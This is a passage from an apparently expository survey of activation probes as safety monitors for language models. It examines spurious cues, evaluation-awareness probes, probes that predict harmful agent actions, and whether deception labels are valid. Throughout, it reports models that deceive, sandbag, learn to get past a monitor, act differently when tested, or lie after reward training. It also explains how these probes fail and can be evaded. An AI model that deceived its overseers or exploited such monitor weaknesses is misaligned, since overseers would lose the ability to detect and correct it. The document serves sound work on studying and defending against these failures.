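Wang and colleagues also trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which estimates from word counts how likely each class is. It used single words or sequences of two or three words, and had no access to the activations. Its accuracy on prompts from the training datasets was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes may rely on similar word patterns.

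That does not follow, because two classifiers can give the same answers for different reasons, just as the two probes in the example above agree on all four training texts. The result does show that words are enough to separate these datasets, so a high score on these datasets cannot show that a probe detects anything more. To find out whether two classifiers use the same cue, a researcher needs to test them on texts where the cue fails.

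Schwarz (2026) ran such a test in *The Entanglement Wall*. The training data were 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The main test set had 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and a similar form, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing malware after an attack.

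| Classifier | AUROC, broad test data | AUROC, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Two text-only classifiers | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |

The text-only classifiers almost matched the probes on the broad data but were close to chance on the pairs, where the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones fairly often. The probes therefore relied partly on topic or wording and partly on something these word statistics did not capture.

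*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 94% accurate, compared with 83% for a classifier that counts words. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the word counter's to 39%, so much of what the probe had learned still applied.

Two detectors can also have the same average score but differ widely on particular kinds of data. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a probe and a text-only classifier on eleven kinds of data, each time leaving the tested kind out of training. Both had a mean AUROC of 0.728. On cases about regulatory compliance, the probe scored 0.783 and the text-only classifier 0.523, while on legal questions the probe scored 0.549 and the text-only classifier 0.865.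 The two detectors probably use different cues, since their scores differ so much in opposite directions.

A text-only baseline is still worth running, because it shows which datasets can support a claim about activations. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports that word statistics alone give an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks, which leaves little for a probe to add. For sentiment, where individual words can mislead because "not bad" is praise, the text-only classifier reached 0.83 and the probe 0.97. How much a probe can add may also depend on which model wrote the text. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the text-only classifier's AUROC on flattering or over-agreeable responses was within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's for Gemma and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama.

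### Bad ranking or a misplaced threshold

The low detection rates on HarmBench and AdvBench have two possible explanations. The probe may rank harmful prompts no higher than harmless ones, which would suggest that it has learned the wrong cue. Or it may rank them well but give all the new prompts lower scores, so that most harmful ones fall below the old threshold. An operator could fix the second problem by choosing a new threshold. Accuracy on a set of only harmful prompts is the true positive rate at one threshold, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

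The results on harmless Dolly prompts help a little. Suppose a probe has a TPR of *t* and an FPR of *f* at some threshold. In a share *t*(1 − *f*) of all pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, the harmful one is above the threshold and the harmless one below it, so the ranking is right. In a share *f*(1 − *t*) the ranking is wrong. Nothing is known about the other pairs, so

*t*(1 − *f*) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − *f*(1 − *t*)

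One probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 41.7% of AdvBench and 14.0% of Dolly. Given only these two rates, its AUROC on the two sets could be anything from 0.36 to 0.92.

A misplaced threshold cannot fully explain the results of some of the other probes. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. When a probe flags only one prompt in a pair of harmful and harmless prompts, it must have scored that prompt higher, and in most such pairs these probes scored the harmless prompt higher. Wang and colleagues' claim is therefore better supported than their figures for harmful prompts alone suggest, although they could have settled the matter by reporting AUROC.

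Other studies have found both problems. Schwarz's probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones less reliably in matched pairs than in the broad data, and their thresholds were badly placed. On the matched pairs, the original thresholds caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 23% to 33%. The original thresholds had flagged at most 1.2% of the XSTest prompts, on which Wang and colleagues' probes gave so many false alarms. So a probe can pass a test with alarming words and still fail when a harmless request shares its topic with a harmful one.

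*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports a case where no threshold would help. The probes were for models that accept both images and text. The researchers moved a probe trained on one benchmark to another and used the new benchmark's labels to choose the best threshold for a 5% false positive rate. The probe caught only 7% to 15% of the harmful cases, while probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34% to 89%.

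### Finding a cue that nobody has named

All these tests start with a guess about the cue. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) describes a way to look for cues without guessing. The study combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Six contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so a probe could label prompts from these datasets correctly just by detecting which dataset they came from. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from sparse-autoencoder features 96.6% of the time.

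Fomin trained a probe on these features, then trained it again with each dataset left out in turn. A feature's retention is the lowest value, over all the left-out datasets, of

weight without the dataset / weight with all the datasets

If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data and 0.2 without one collection of emails, its retention is 0.1, which means most of its apparent value came from recognising those emails. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts that depended on particular datasets.

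An ordinary linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the training datasets and 0.912 when their dataset was left out of training. The loss was much smaller than Wang and colleagues found with only two training datasets, although the measures differ. Fomin also tried standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight or removing the directions that identify a dataset. None of them closed the gap, partly because the directions that identify datasets overlap with those that identify attacks.

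Retention can expose a cue only if the cue varies between datasets. If every attack dataset contained the same stock phrases, those phrases would keep their weight whichever dataset Fomin left out.

### Whether a prompt is a test

Researchers also use probes to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability might behave well only during tests. Researchers usually train a probe to separate benchmark questions from users' requests. But the two also differ in format, since many benchmark questions are multiple-choice with a fixed layout.

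*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates the two properties with four sets of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. One set contains users' requests that a language model rewrote as benchmark questions. The set of free-form test prompts contains the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for conversational reasoning. Devbunova trained the standard probe on only the first and third sets in the table, which were matched in length, and the paired probe on all four. The figures are the percentages of prompts that each probe classified as a test.

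| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| First lines of MuTual dialogues | Test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' requests | Ordinary use | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe detected the layout of users' requests rather than their tone. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect. The results were nearly the same at every layer tested. Devbunova concludes only that probes trained in the usual way are poor evidence of evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

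Pairing the data broke the probe's reliance on format, but it is less clear whether the new probe detects evaluation. Its test prompts came from the same four sets as its training prompts, so it may well have learned other spurious cues, perhaps by recognising MuTual dialogues and the rewriting model's style. The first line of a dialogue may contain no sign of a test, in which case the probe could identify it as a test prompt only by its source. Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which exist to test models, and neither probe classified any of them as a test.

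Later probes still do not transfer reliably. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Another probe reached 0.931 on one benchmark but did worse than chance on a second.

### The situation and the coming action

A monitor for AI agents would be most useful if it gave a warning before the agent did anything harmful. At that point, the model has already processed a prompt that may describe a tempting or dangerous situation, and a probe could respond to that situation regardless of what the model goes on to do.

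In their ICML 2026 workshop paper *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods for predicting harmful actions. Their probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified the subject area of a prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When they trained on one subject area and tested on another, they found no gain in five of six cases.

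A second method used the direction that separated a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model from the original. It distinguished the two versions perfectly, but its score did not cross the threshold in any of the 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action. The third method measured emotion concepts in Gemma in a scenario about blackmail. Fomin and colleagues compared two prompts with the same beginning and found no difference in the model's state before the first word that differed, as expected, because the activations up to that point depend only on the text so far. A high score before that word might indicate a risky situation, but it could not show which of the two continuations would follow.

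It may help to apply the probe after the model has reasoned about the problem. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can either act or abstain, compared probes with a classifier that read only the prompt text. The probes did only slightly better than the classifier before the model reasoned but much better afterwards, which suggests that information about the decision appeared in the activations during the reasoning.

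Another remedy is to compare two scores from the same situation. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes for sabotage and deception that score a model's activations after a question about its conduct, once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No". The researchers subtract one score from the other, which removes anything the situation adds equally to both. A cue that affects the two answers differently would remain.

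### When a spurious cue is good enough

An operator can accept all these results and still defend the probe, because a spurious cue is good enough for a detector as long as it occurs with harmful requests in deployment. If a cue causes false alarms, the operator can add harmless examples that share it, called hard negatives, to the training data. Kramár and colleagues counted errors on hard negatives separately when they scored their Gemini probes.

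Probes trained on hard negatives can work well. When Schwarz trained new probes on some of the matched pairs and tested them on others, the AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. The new probes also reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections of pairs without further training. This is strong evidence against the view that probes can only learn superficial patterns from harmful prompts, and it shows how much a probe's performance depends on its training data.

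But hard negatives can introduce new cues. Text-only classifiers trained on Schwarz's matched pairs also did well, with AUROCs of 0.865 to 0.955, and adding activations gave no measurable improvement on the main set of 70 pairs. The texts in each pair shared a topic but evidently still differed in wording. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) reports a related problem with extra spam examples written by a language model. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because they began to fit the language model's style.

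Removing the obvious cue may also change little. Sadhu and colleagues used compliance cases that stated the outcome, such as a fine for violating privacy. Deleting that statement lowered their probe's AUROC only from 0.968 to 0.952, because other words in the case still indicated the label.

The operator's defence is weakest when other people control the cue. Someone who wants dangerous help can rephrase a request, so a probe that relies on phrasing will miss the people who try hardest to avoid it. Its false alarms also fall on particular users. At the thresholds in Schwarz's main test, a security analyst would find most legitimate requests blocked, even if the overall false positive rate looked low because few users ask about malware.

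A cue can also stop working when the operator's policy changes. Sadhu and colleagues describe a rule that a company must delete personal data within 90 days, and a case where it kept data for 400 days. A detector correctly flagged the case, but still flagged it after they deleted the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one. Removing or changing the rule left detection accuracy unchanged for every guard model and activation probe they tested. One guard identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, yet hardly changed its verdicts when the researchers replaced that clause with one permitting the conduct. These detectors may work for a company whose rules never change, but if the company relaxes a rule, they will continue to report violations of the old one.

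For some behaviours, nobody can collect the pairs of examples that would expose a bad cue. A developer can write harmless requests about malware, but cannot easily find two situations that are identical except that the model schemes in only one. Even when pairs exist, they help only if they are labelled correctly.

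## Whether the labels stand for the behaviour

Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech labels, which came from the Penn Treebank, describe the text, so anyone who doubts the tag for "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." can check it against the sentence and the annotators' rules. A deception label instead describes the model that wrote the text. Whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the model believed and was trying to achieve, and nobody can read either from a transcript.

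Safety researchers therefore label something they can check and hope it correlates with the behaviour they care about. In each case below, a high AUROC shows less about that behaviour than a name like "deception probe" suggests.

| Source of the label | What researchers check | What a high AUROC shows |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement of the input | Whether experts or a language model call the text dangerous | The probe ranks texts much as the judge would |
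| An instruction to lie | Whether the prompt asked for honesty or deception | The probe can tell which instruction the model received |
| A checked false answer | Whether the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt but not under pressure | The probe picks out answers that changed under pressure |
| A model trained to misbehave | Whether the model shows the trained behaviour | The probe recognises that behaviour, which may be a reflex |
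| A written chain of thought | Whether the model's reasoning mentions a plan to deceive | The probe detects deception that the model also writes down |

### How GPT-4o labelled the high-stakes data

Judgements of the input raise the fewest doubts, because a second judge can read the same text. McKenzie and colleagues produced their high-stakes labels in this way:

1. GPT-4o scored each text from 1 (extremely low stakes) to 10 (extremely high) and rated its own confidence on the same scale.
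2. The researchers discarded texts with scores from 4 to 7. Scores of 1 to 3 became "low-stakes" and scores of 8 to 10 "high-stakes".
3. They discarded texts with a confidence below 8. For the outside test sets, the paper gives this cut-off as 8 in one place and 6 in another.
4. They removed training messages with words that gave the label away to a word-counting classifier.
5. They annotated 20 texts from each of the six test sets themselves, with two people reading each text.

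Two annotators agreed on whether the stakes were high or low 78% of the time, and an annotator agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time. If GPT-4o were always right and each annotator independently made a mistake 13% of the time, two annotators would agree 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²), which is close to the observed figure. But the samples were small, with margins of error of 9 to 14 points, and the annotators were the researchers. On Aya Redteaming, where many prompts require knowledge of a particular culture, the annotators agreed with each other only 58% of the time and with GPT-4o 75% of the time.

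McKenzie and colleagues concede that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes instead of a broader one. An operator who would otherwise pay GPT-4o to read every conversation may want that. Sometimes, though, the text alone is not enough to tell whether a conversation is high-stakes. Quoting a share price is routine, but McKenzie and colleagues consider it high-stakes when an AI agent supplies live trading information for a financial company.

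Discarding the ambiguous texts can raise a probe's score without any change to the probe. Suppose half the high-stakes texts and half the low-stakes ones are borderline. A probe ranks a pair correctly 98% of the time if both texts are clear, 85% of the time if one is borderline and 60% of the time if both are. On all the texts, its AUROC is

0.25 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.82

The figure is 0.98 on the clear texts alone. The average AUROC of 0.916 in the high-stakes study therefore applies to conversations that GPT-4o could easily classify. The filter is defensible because a borderline text may have no right answer, but an operator's monitor must still score such texts, and a treebank tags hard words as well as easy ones. Every method in the study benefited from the same filter, so the comparison between probes and language models is more reliable than the scores, although one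 method could still be better than another at borderline cases.

Stakes cannot serve as a proxy for deception either. When McKenzie and colleagues scored existing deception datasets for stakes, higher stakes were associated with more deception in some datasets, but with less in one where Llama-3.3-70B could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor.

### Three reasons to doubt a deception label

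Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something, and consider the shortage of such examples the main obstacle to progress on detecting it.

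The first problem Smith and colleagues raise is that deceptive behaviour may be a conditioned response. A dog may whine at the door because whining has led to play in the garden, without thinking about what its owner believes, whereas a poker player who bluffs does think about the opponent's beliefs. Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The summaries alone don't show whether it was following a plan to get past the monitor or had a habit of writing critically about certain nationalities. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether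 its behaviour changes too, just as they could check whether the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical.

Role-play causes the second problem. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was trying to deceive anyone, since an author who writes dialogue for a liar does not deceive the reader.

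Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts like MASK's in real use. The larger and newer models mostly rated MASK's prompts much less plausible than prompts written by real developers. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. These answers are only suggestive evidence about what a model represents while it plays the agent because, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, the question draws attention to how artificial the scene is.

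The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. A researcher might label Gemini's later claims to be Qwen as lies. But when a user told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it usually still claimed to be Qwen. After a MASK scenario or a prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen, the same request almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen seems to have changed its belief, which would make its false statement honest.

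Obedience could also explain this result. An order to stop role-playing cancels an instruction to pretend, but it does not clearly cancel a system prompt that states who the model is. Smith and colleagues rejected this explanation because the "pretend" prompt had a different effect, but an obedient model would also treat the two prompts differently. The label remains doubtful under either explanation.

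All three problems arise because beliefs are hard to infer from behaviour. Biologists can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. Nobody is as sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything. A model that only converses also takes no actions apart from making statements, so when two statements conflict, an observer has little reason to pick one over the other as its real belief.

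### Labels that record an instruction

The objections apply directly to *Caught in the Act*, by Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025). They gave six models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions reduced to two options, and told them to argue for one. They asked for arguments that would persuade an expert, "regardless of their factual accuracy". Arguments for the wrong option counted as deceptive, and arguments for the right one as non-deceptive. A linear probe on the last token's activations was close to chance for the smallest models, 70% to 80% accurate for larger ones, and more than 90% accurate for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason.

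Both kinds of argument came from the same prompt with a different option filled in, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting a request to deceive. But a model that argues for an assigned side is doing what the user asked, and the user knows it. The filters that Boxo and colleagues describe check whether an argument supports the assigned option, not whether the model knew that the option was wrong. A small model that believed the wrong answer would be labelled deceptive for sincerely defending it. This could partly explain why the probes did so badly on small models.

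The study's high accuracy is therefore evidence that the probes detect arguments for wrong answers. Boxo and colleagues also removed the direction a probe had used, trained a new probe, and repeated the process. In the larger models, accuracy fell to chance only after dozens of rounds. They describe the many directions they found as related to deception, but the result fits directions related to wrong answers equally well. They acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments "may not capture true deception".

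Other studies label each example by the instruction the model was given. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts for 16 kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tries pairs in which one prompt asks the model to play a trustworthy person and the other an untrustworthy one. It reuses an older training set in which every statement is true, so the examples labelled deceptive contain no false statements and differ from the honest ones only in the instruction.

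*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested what probes learn from such labels. It used a game in which a model could lie about a value, and inserted responses that did not state the value and so could not be lies. The probes still separated honest from deceptive instructions. On the model's own responses, they did not consistently rank lies above honest answers.

The system prompt can also give away the label in a test. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked models factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. A probe could separate the true answers from the false ones just by recognising the character's prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt and scored the probes again. These are AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B:

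| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True facts after an honest or dishonest instruction, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| True facts after an honest or untruthful instruction, principal component analysis | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after an instruction to be honest or to lie | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
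| True and false answers, some after an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The first two probes had almost the same training data, but only the first fell below chance, so the source of the labels does not fully determine what a probe learns. The last two probes kept their scores. Neither could learn to predict its labels from the system prompt alone, since each prompt in their training data appeared with both true and false answers. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe to ignore whether an answer follows instructions.

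### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues discuss five workarounds, and none of them fully removes the doubt about labels.

Researchers could try to detect statements that the model knows to be false, rather than intentions. Such statements are easier to elicit, and Smith and colleagues argue that an agent that can deceive must also be able to say something it knows is false. But this approach would miss some deception, because Berger found that models can also deceive with statements that are true but misleading. Researchers would also still have to establish what the model believes, so role-play and changed beliefs would remain problems.

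The answer key used to label lies can also be wrong. *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, audited a dataset in which Llama-3.3-70B answers questions about dangerous knowledge. The dataset labels a wrong answer as a lie if the model answered correctly under harmless phrasings, so if the key is wrong, switching to the right answer counts as lying. In the audit, another model disagreed with the key in 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies.

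MASK has a different weakness, because it checks each response against a single fact. In one example, a church's assistant admits to a visitor that staff know about rodents in the building but invents the claim that the animals stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK labels the response honest because the assistant did not deny what the staff knew.

von Klinski and colleagues remove the uncertainty about role-play by choosing a definition. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, even if it suits the character the model is playing. They sample five answers to each question to check that the assistant is consistent. Their reason is practical, since users see the same false content whatever the model's motive. A high score then shows that a probe detects departures from the assistant's usual answers, which is useful but is not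 evidence of an intention to deceive.

A second workaround is to take labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, so a test built on it cannot distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of written plans to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for the models of 2025, which needed to write out complicated plans. Later models may not need to, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning.

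The third is to train a model to deceive. Training examples can change what a model does without giving it a belief that contradicts its statements. *Did you lie?* surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The developers of one family, trained to underperform on tests, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

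*Did you lie?* therefore trains models whose reasoning reveals the belief. One model reasons that the user is a woman and chooses feminine forms when it translates her sentence into French, but denies knowing her gender when she asks. On new tasks that did not mention the secret, two base models trained this way used the learned gender in 60% and 78% of cases.

This evidence is better, but the researchers acknowledge a circularity in it. Proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only use lies that some method can already catch. The best detector in these tests was a language model that read the reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to choose the examples. The study's "Did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on models only prompted to lie and 0.75 on the trained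 ones. Some of that drop may come from errors in the trained models' labels, which are only probably right.

Asking a model about its behaviour is no substitute for checking the labels. Llama-3.3-70B, the base for many of the surveyed models, was asked about four bad habits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations. For each habit, 17.5% to 20% of the answers were admissions.

Researchers could also study deception in ordinary use, especially by agents whose actions may contradict what they report. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this fourth approach, but they warn that natural cases have more possible explanations than staged ones, and that the models of 2025 might not deceive strategically in such settings. By September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues had cited an AI Security Institute report as evidence of AI manipulating real people to advance its objectives.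 *AgentDecept* (2026) takes its labels from the behaviour of agents that use software tools under pressure, and defines separate targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation. A probe that does well on such labels detects misleading reports, which an operator would want to know about even if they result from a reflex rather than a strategy.

The last workaround is to train the probe on simple deception and hope that it also detects strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can check whether this has worked without trustworthy examples of strategic deception, though they do not claim that it will fail. A developer would need such a check before pausing a model on a probe's evidence.

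### Learning from a handful of verified cases

If good labels are scarce, a probe that needs very few of them would help. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on one to ten positive examples and compared using an equal number of negative examples with using all the negatives they had. They used spam emails with Gemma 2 9B, and dishonest answers from MASK with Llama-3.3-70B.

Using all the negatives (1,750 emails or 340 honest answers) raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. At an FPR of 1%, the TPR rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on MASK. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the AUROC hardly changed. The benefit only partly carried over to text messages, where probes trained on a few spam emails gained 0.012 in AUROC but lost 3.1 percentage points of TPR. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, though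 the trend was uneven.

This makes the scarcity of examples less of a problem, and it could indirectly reduce the doubt about labels, because a team that needs only three cases can spend days on each, testing whether the model was playing a role or following a habit. But Tyagi and Heimersheim assume that the few positives are already verified, and their honesty experiment takes its labels from MASK. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly under neutral prompts, which excludes wrong answers caused by ignorance but not those caused by role-play.

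The negative labels need checking too. Suppose a developer has three verified cases of deception and 1,750 ordinary transcripts that everyone assumes are honest. If the model deceived without being caught in 0.5% of the ordinary transcripts, about nine deceptive transcripts are labelled "honest", three times as many as are labelled "deceptive".

Testing a probe still requires many verified positive examples. With three, the measured true positive rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested their probes on sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which a developer with three cases of real deception could not assemble.

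### When imperfect labels are good enough

People who judge a probe by its errors can reply that they don't need perfect labels. *Did you lie?* calls one version of this reply the "weak hope" that a lie detector can be one of several tools for finding bad behaviour, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lies. For that purpose, showing that a model pursued a hidden goal may be enough, whatever the model believed. The "strong hope" is to make confident claims about a model's beliefs, which requires evidence about those beliefs.

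Arithmetic supports the reply if the labelling errors are random. Let *p* be the probability that a text with certain activations is really a lie. Suppose that labellers mark a share *m* of real lies as honest and a share *f* of honest texts as lies, whatever the activations are. The probability that the text carries the label "lie" is then

*f* + (1 − *f* − *m*) × *p*

This rises with *p* as long as *f* and *m* add up to less than 1. A probe that learned the faulty labels perfectly would therefore rank texts in the same order as one that learned the true labels, but it would need more examples.

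Random errors in the test data make a good probe look worse than it is. If a share *a* of the texts labelled as lies are honest and a share *b* of those labelled honest are lies, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If every disagreement in the audit of Llama's answers were a random labelling error, *a* would be 0.34 and *b* would be 0.13. A perfect lie detector would then have a measured AUROC of only 0.77, though better detectors would still score higher than worse ones.

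The reply fails when the errors follow something that the activations encode, such as an instruction or a fictional setting. If half the supposed lies in a dataset were role-play and the other half were real, a probe that detects only fiction would rank the role-played half above every honest text and the real lies no better than chance. Its AUROC would be 0.75 on this dataset and 0.5 on real lies. More data labelled the same way would not reveal the problem, because the test labels would contain the same kind of error as the training labels. A developer is more likely to notice it by testing the probe on labels from another source, such as a comparison of an agent's reports with its recorded actions, where fiction and lying are less likely to occur together.

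## Whether tests on new data can replace the older controls

Testing on new data gives people who build detectors a good defence for dropping the older controls. A probe that depends on memorised inputs or surface cues should do badly on data that lack them, so if it does well there, no separate experiment is needed to rule them out. Such tests have exposed failures, including harmful-request probes that missed most prompts from unfamiliar datasets and averaging probes that missed requests buried in long documents.

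*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the reasoning with a network that tells pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The network could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location (stars and moons tended to appear in different places). All three rules work on test pictures from the same source. The pixel-counting rule fails on a test set with random sizes, but the network had learned to use location, which random sizes alone would not reveal.

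New data can therefore replace a control only if they break the link between the cue and the property. Suppose a probe reads nothing but a yes-or-no cue, which matches the label for a share *a* of the harmful texts and the same share of the harmless ones. Its TPR is *a* and its FPR is 1 − *a*, so

AUROC = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 = *a*

If the cue matches the label in 95% of the texts from a new website, this probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on them, so it looks excellent. Its AUROC falls to 0.5 only if the cue is unrelated to the label, and to 0 if the cue always indicates the wrong label. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) states the requirement in terms of construct validity: a probe's score may correlate with a related property, but it should not depend on that property when the target is held fixed.

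### How far truth probes transfer

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 blog post, reports a test of how well probes transfer between datasets. The author trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight training methods, ten layers and 18 datasets, which ranged from film reviews to comparisons of numbers. The author tested each probe on all the datasets and divided its accuracy on each by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onward, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the best probe's accuracy. The probe that generalised best recovered 92.8% on average.

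Reporting a probe's accuracy on a new dataset as a share of the best probe's accuracy makes transfer look better than it is, because guessing already gives about 50% accuracy. If the best probe for a dataset is right 90% of the time, a probe that recovers 80% of that accuracy is right 72% of the time. This is a gain of 22 percentage points over guessing, or 55% of the best probe's 40-point gain.

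Most of these dataset changes also leave some cues in place. On any topic, true statements tend to be more probable text than false ones. The post therefore tests the probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with popular but false answers, and concludes that 94.6% of the probes that transferred well measured more than probability. Marks and Tegmark had earlier used negated statements for the same purpose. For negated translations, a statement's truth had a correlation of −0.89 with the log-probability that Llama 2 70B gave it. According to the post, negation does separate truth from probability, but it is doubtful that it separates truth from what people believe.

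### When truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how a probe can pass every test on honest answers without anyone knowing what it detects. In the study's main game, the system prompt states whether a flag is 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers in a letter code that changes on every trial, so the letter alone does not reveal the value.

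The last column of this table gives invented scores for a probe that reads the expected answer:

| Who asks | True value | Expected answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on the ally trials, where the true value and the expected answer are the same. The probe could fit the labels by learning either one. Testing it on ally trials with new wording or new topics would not show which one it learned, because the two would still match. The researcher would need the rival trials, where they differ.

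On the rival trials, this probe has an AUROC of 0 for the true value, whereas a probe with no information about the value would score about 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. This is as informative as ranking every pair correctly, because reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 1. For any probe, the AUROCs for the true value and the expected answer add up to 1 on rival trials, because the two labels are always opposite.

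In the main experiment, Gemma 2 9B received rewards for lying to rivals until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had a mean AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

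The second kind of probe is trained to rank both ally and rival trials correctly with the same weights, so it is not just the first kind reversed. It may still be reading something simple, such as a copy of the value stated in the prompt. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. With a Gemma model instructed to lie, probes trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 at deeper layers, so they were probably not reading a copied token.

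In this comparison, the probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, 700 against 350, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain. They also needed labelled lies, which a developer who has never caught the model lying does not have.

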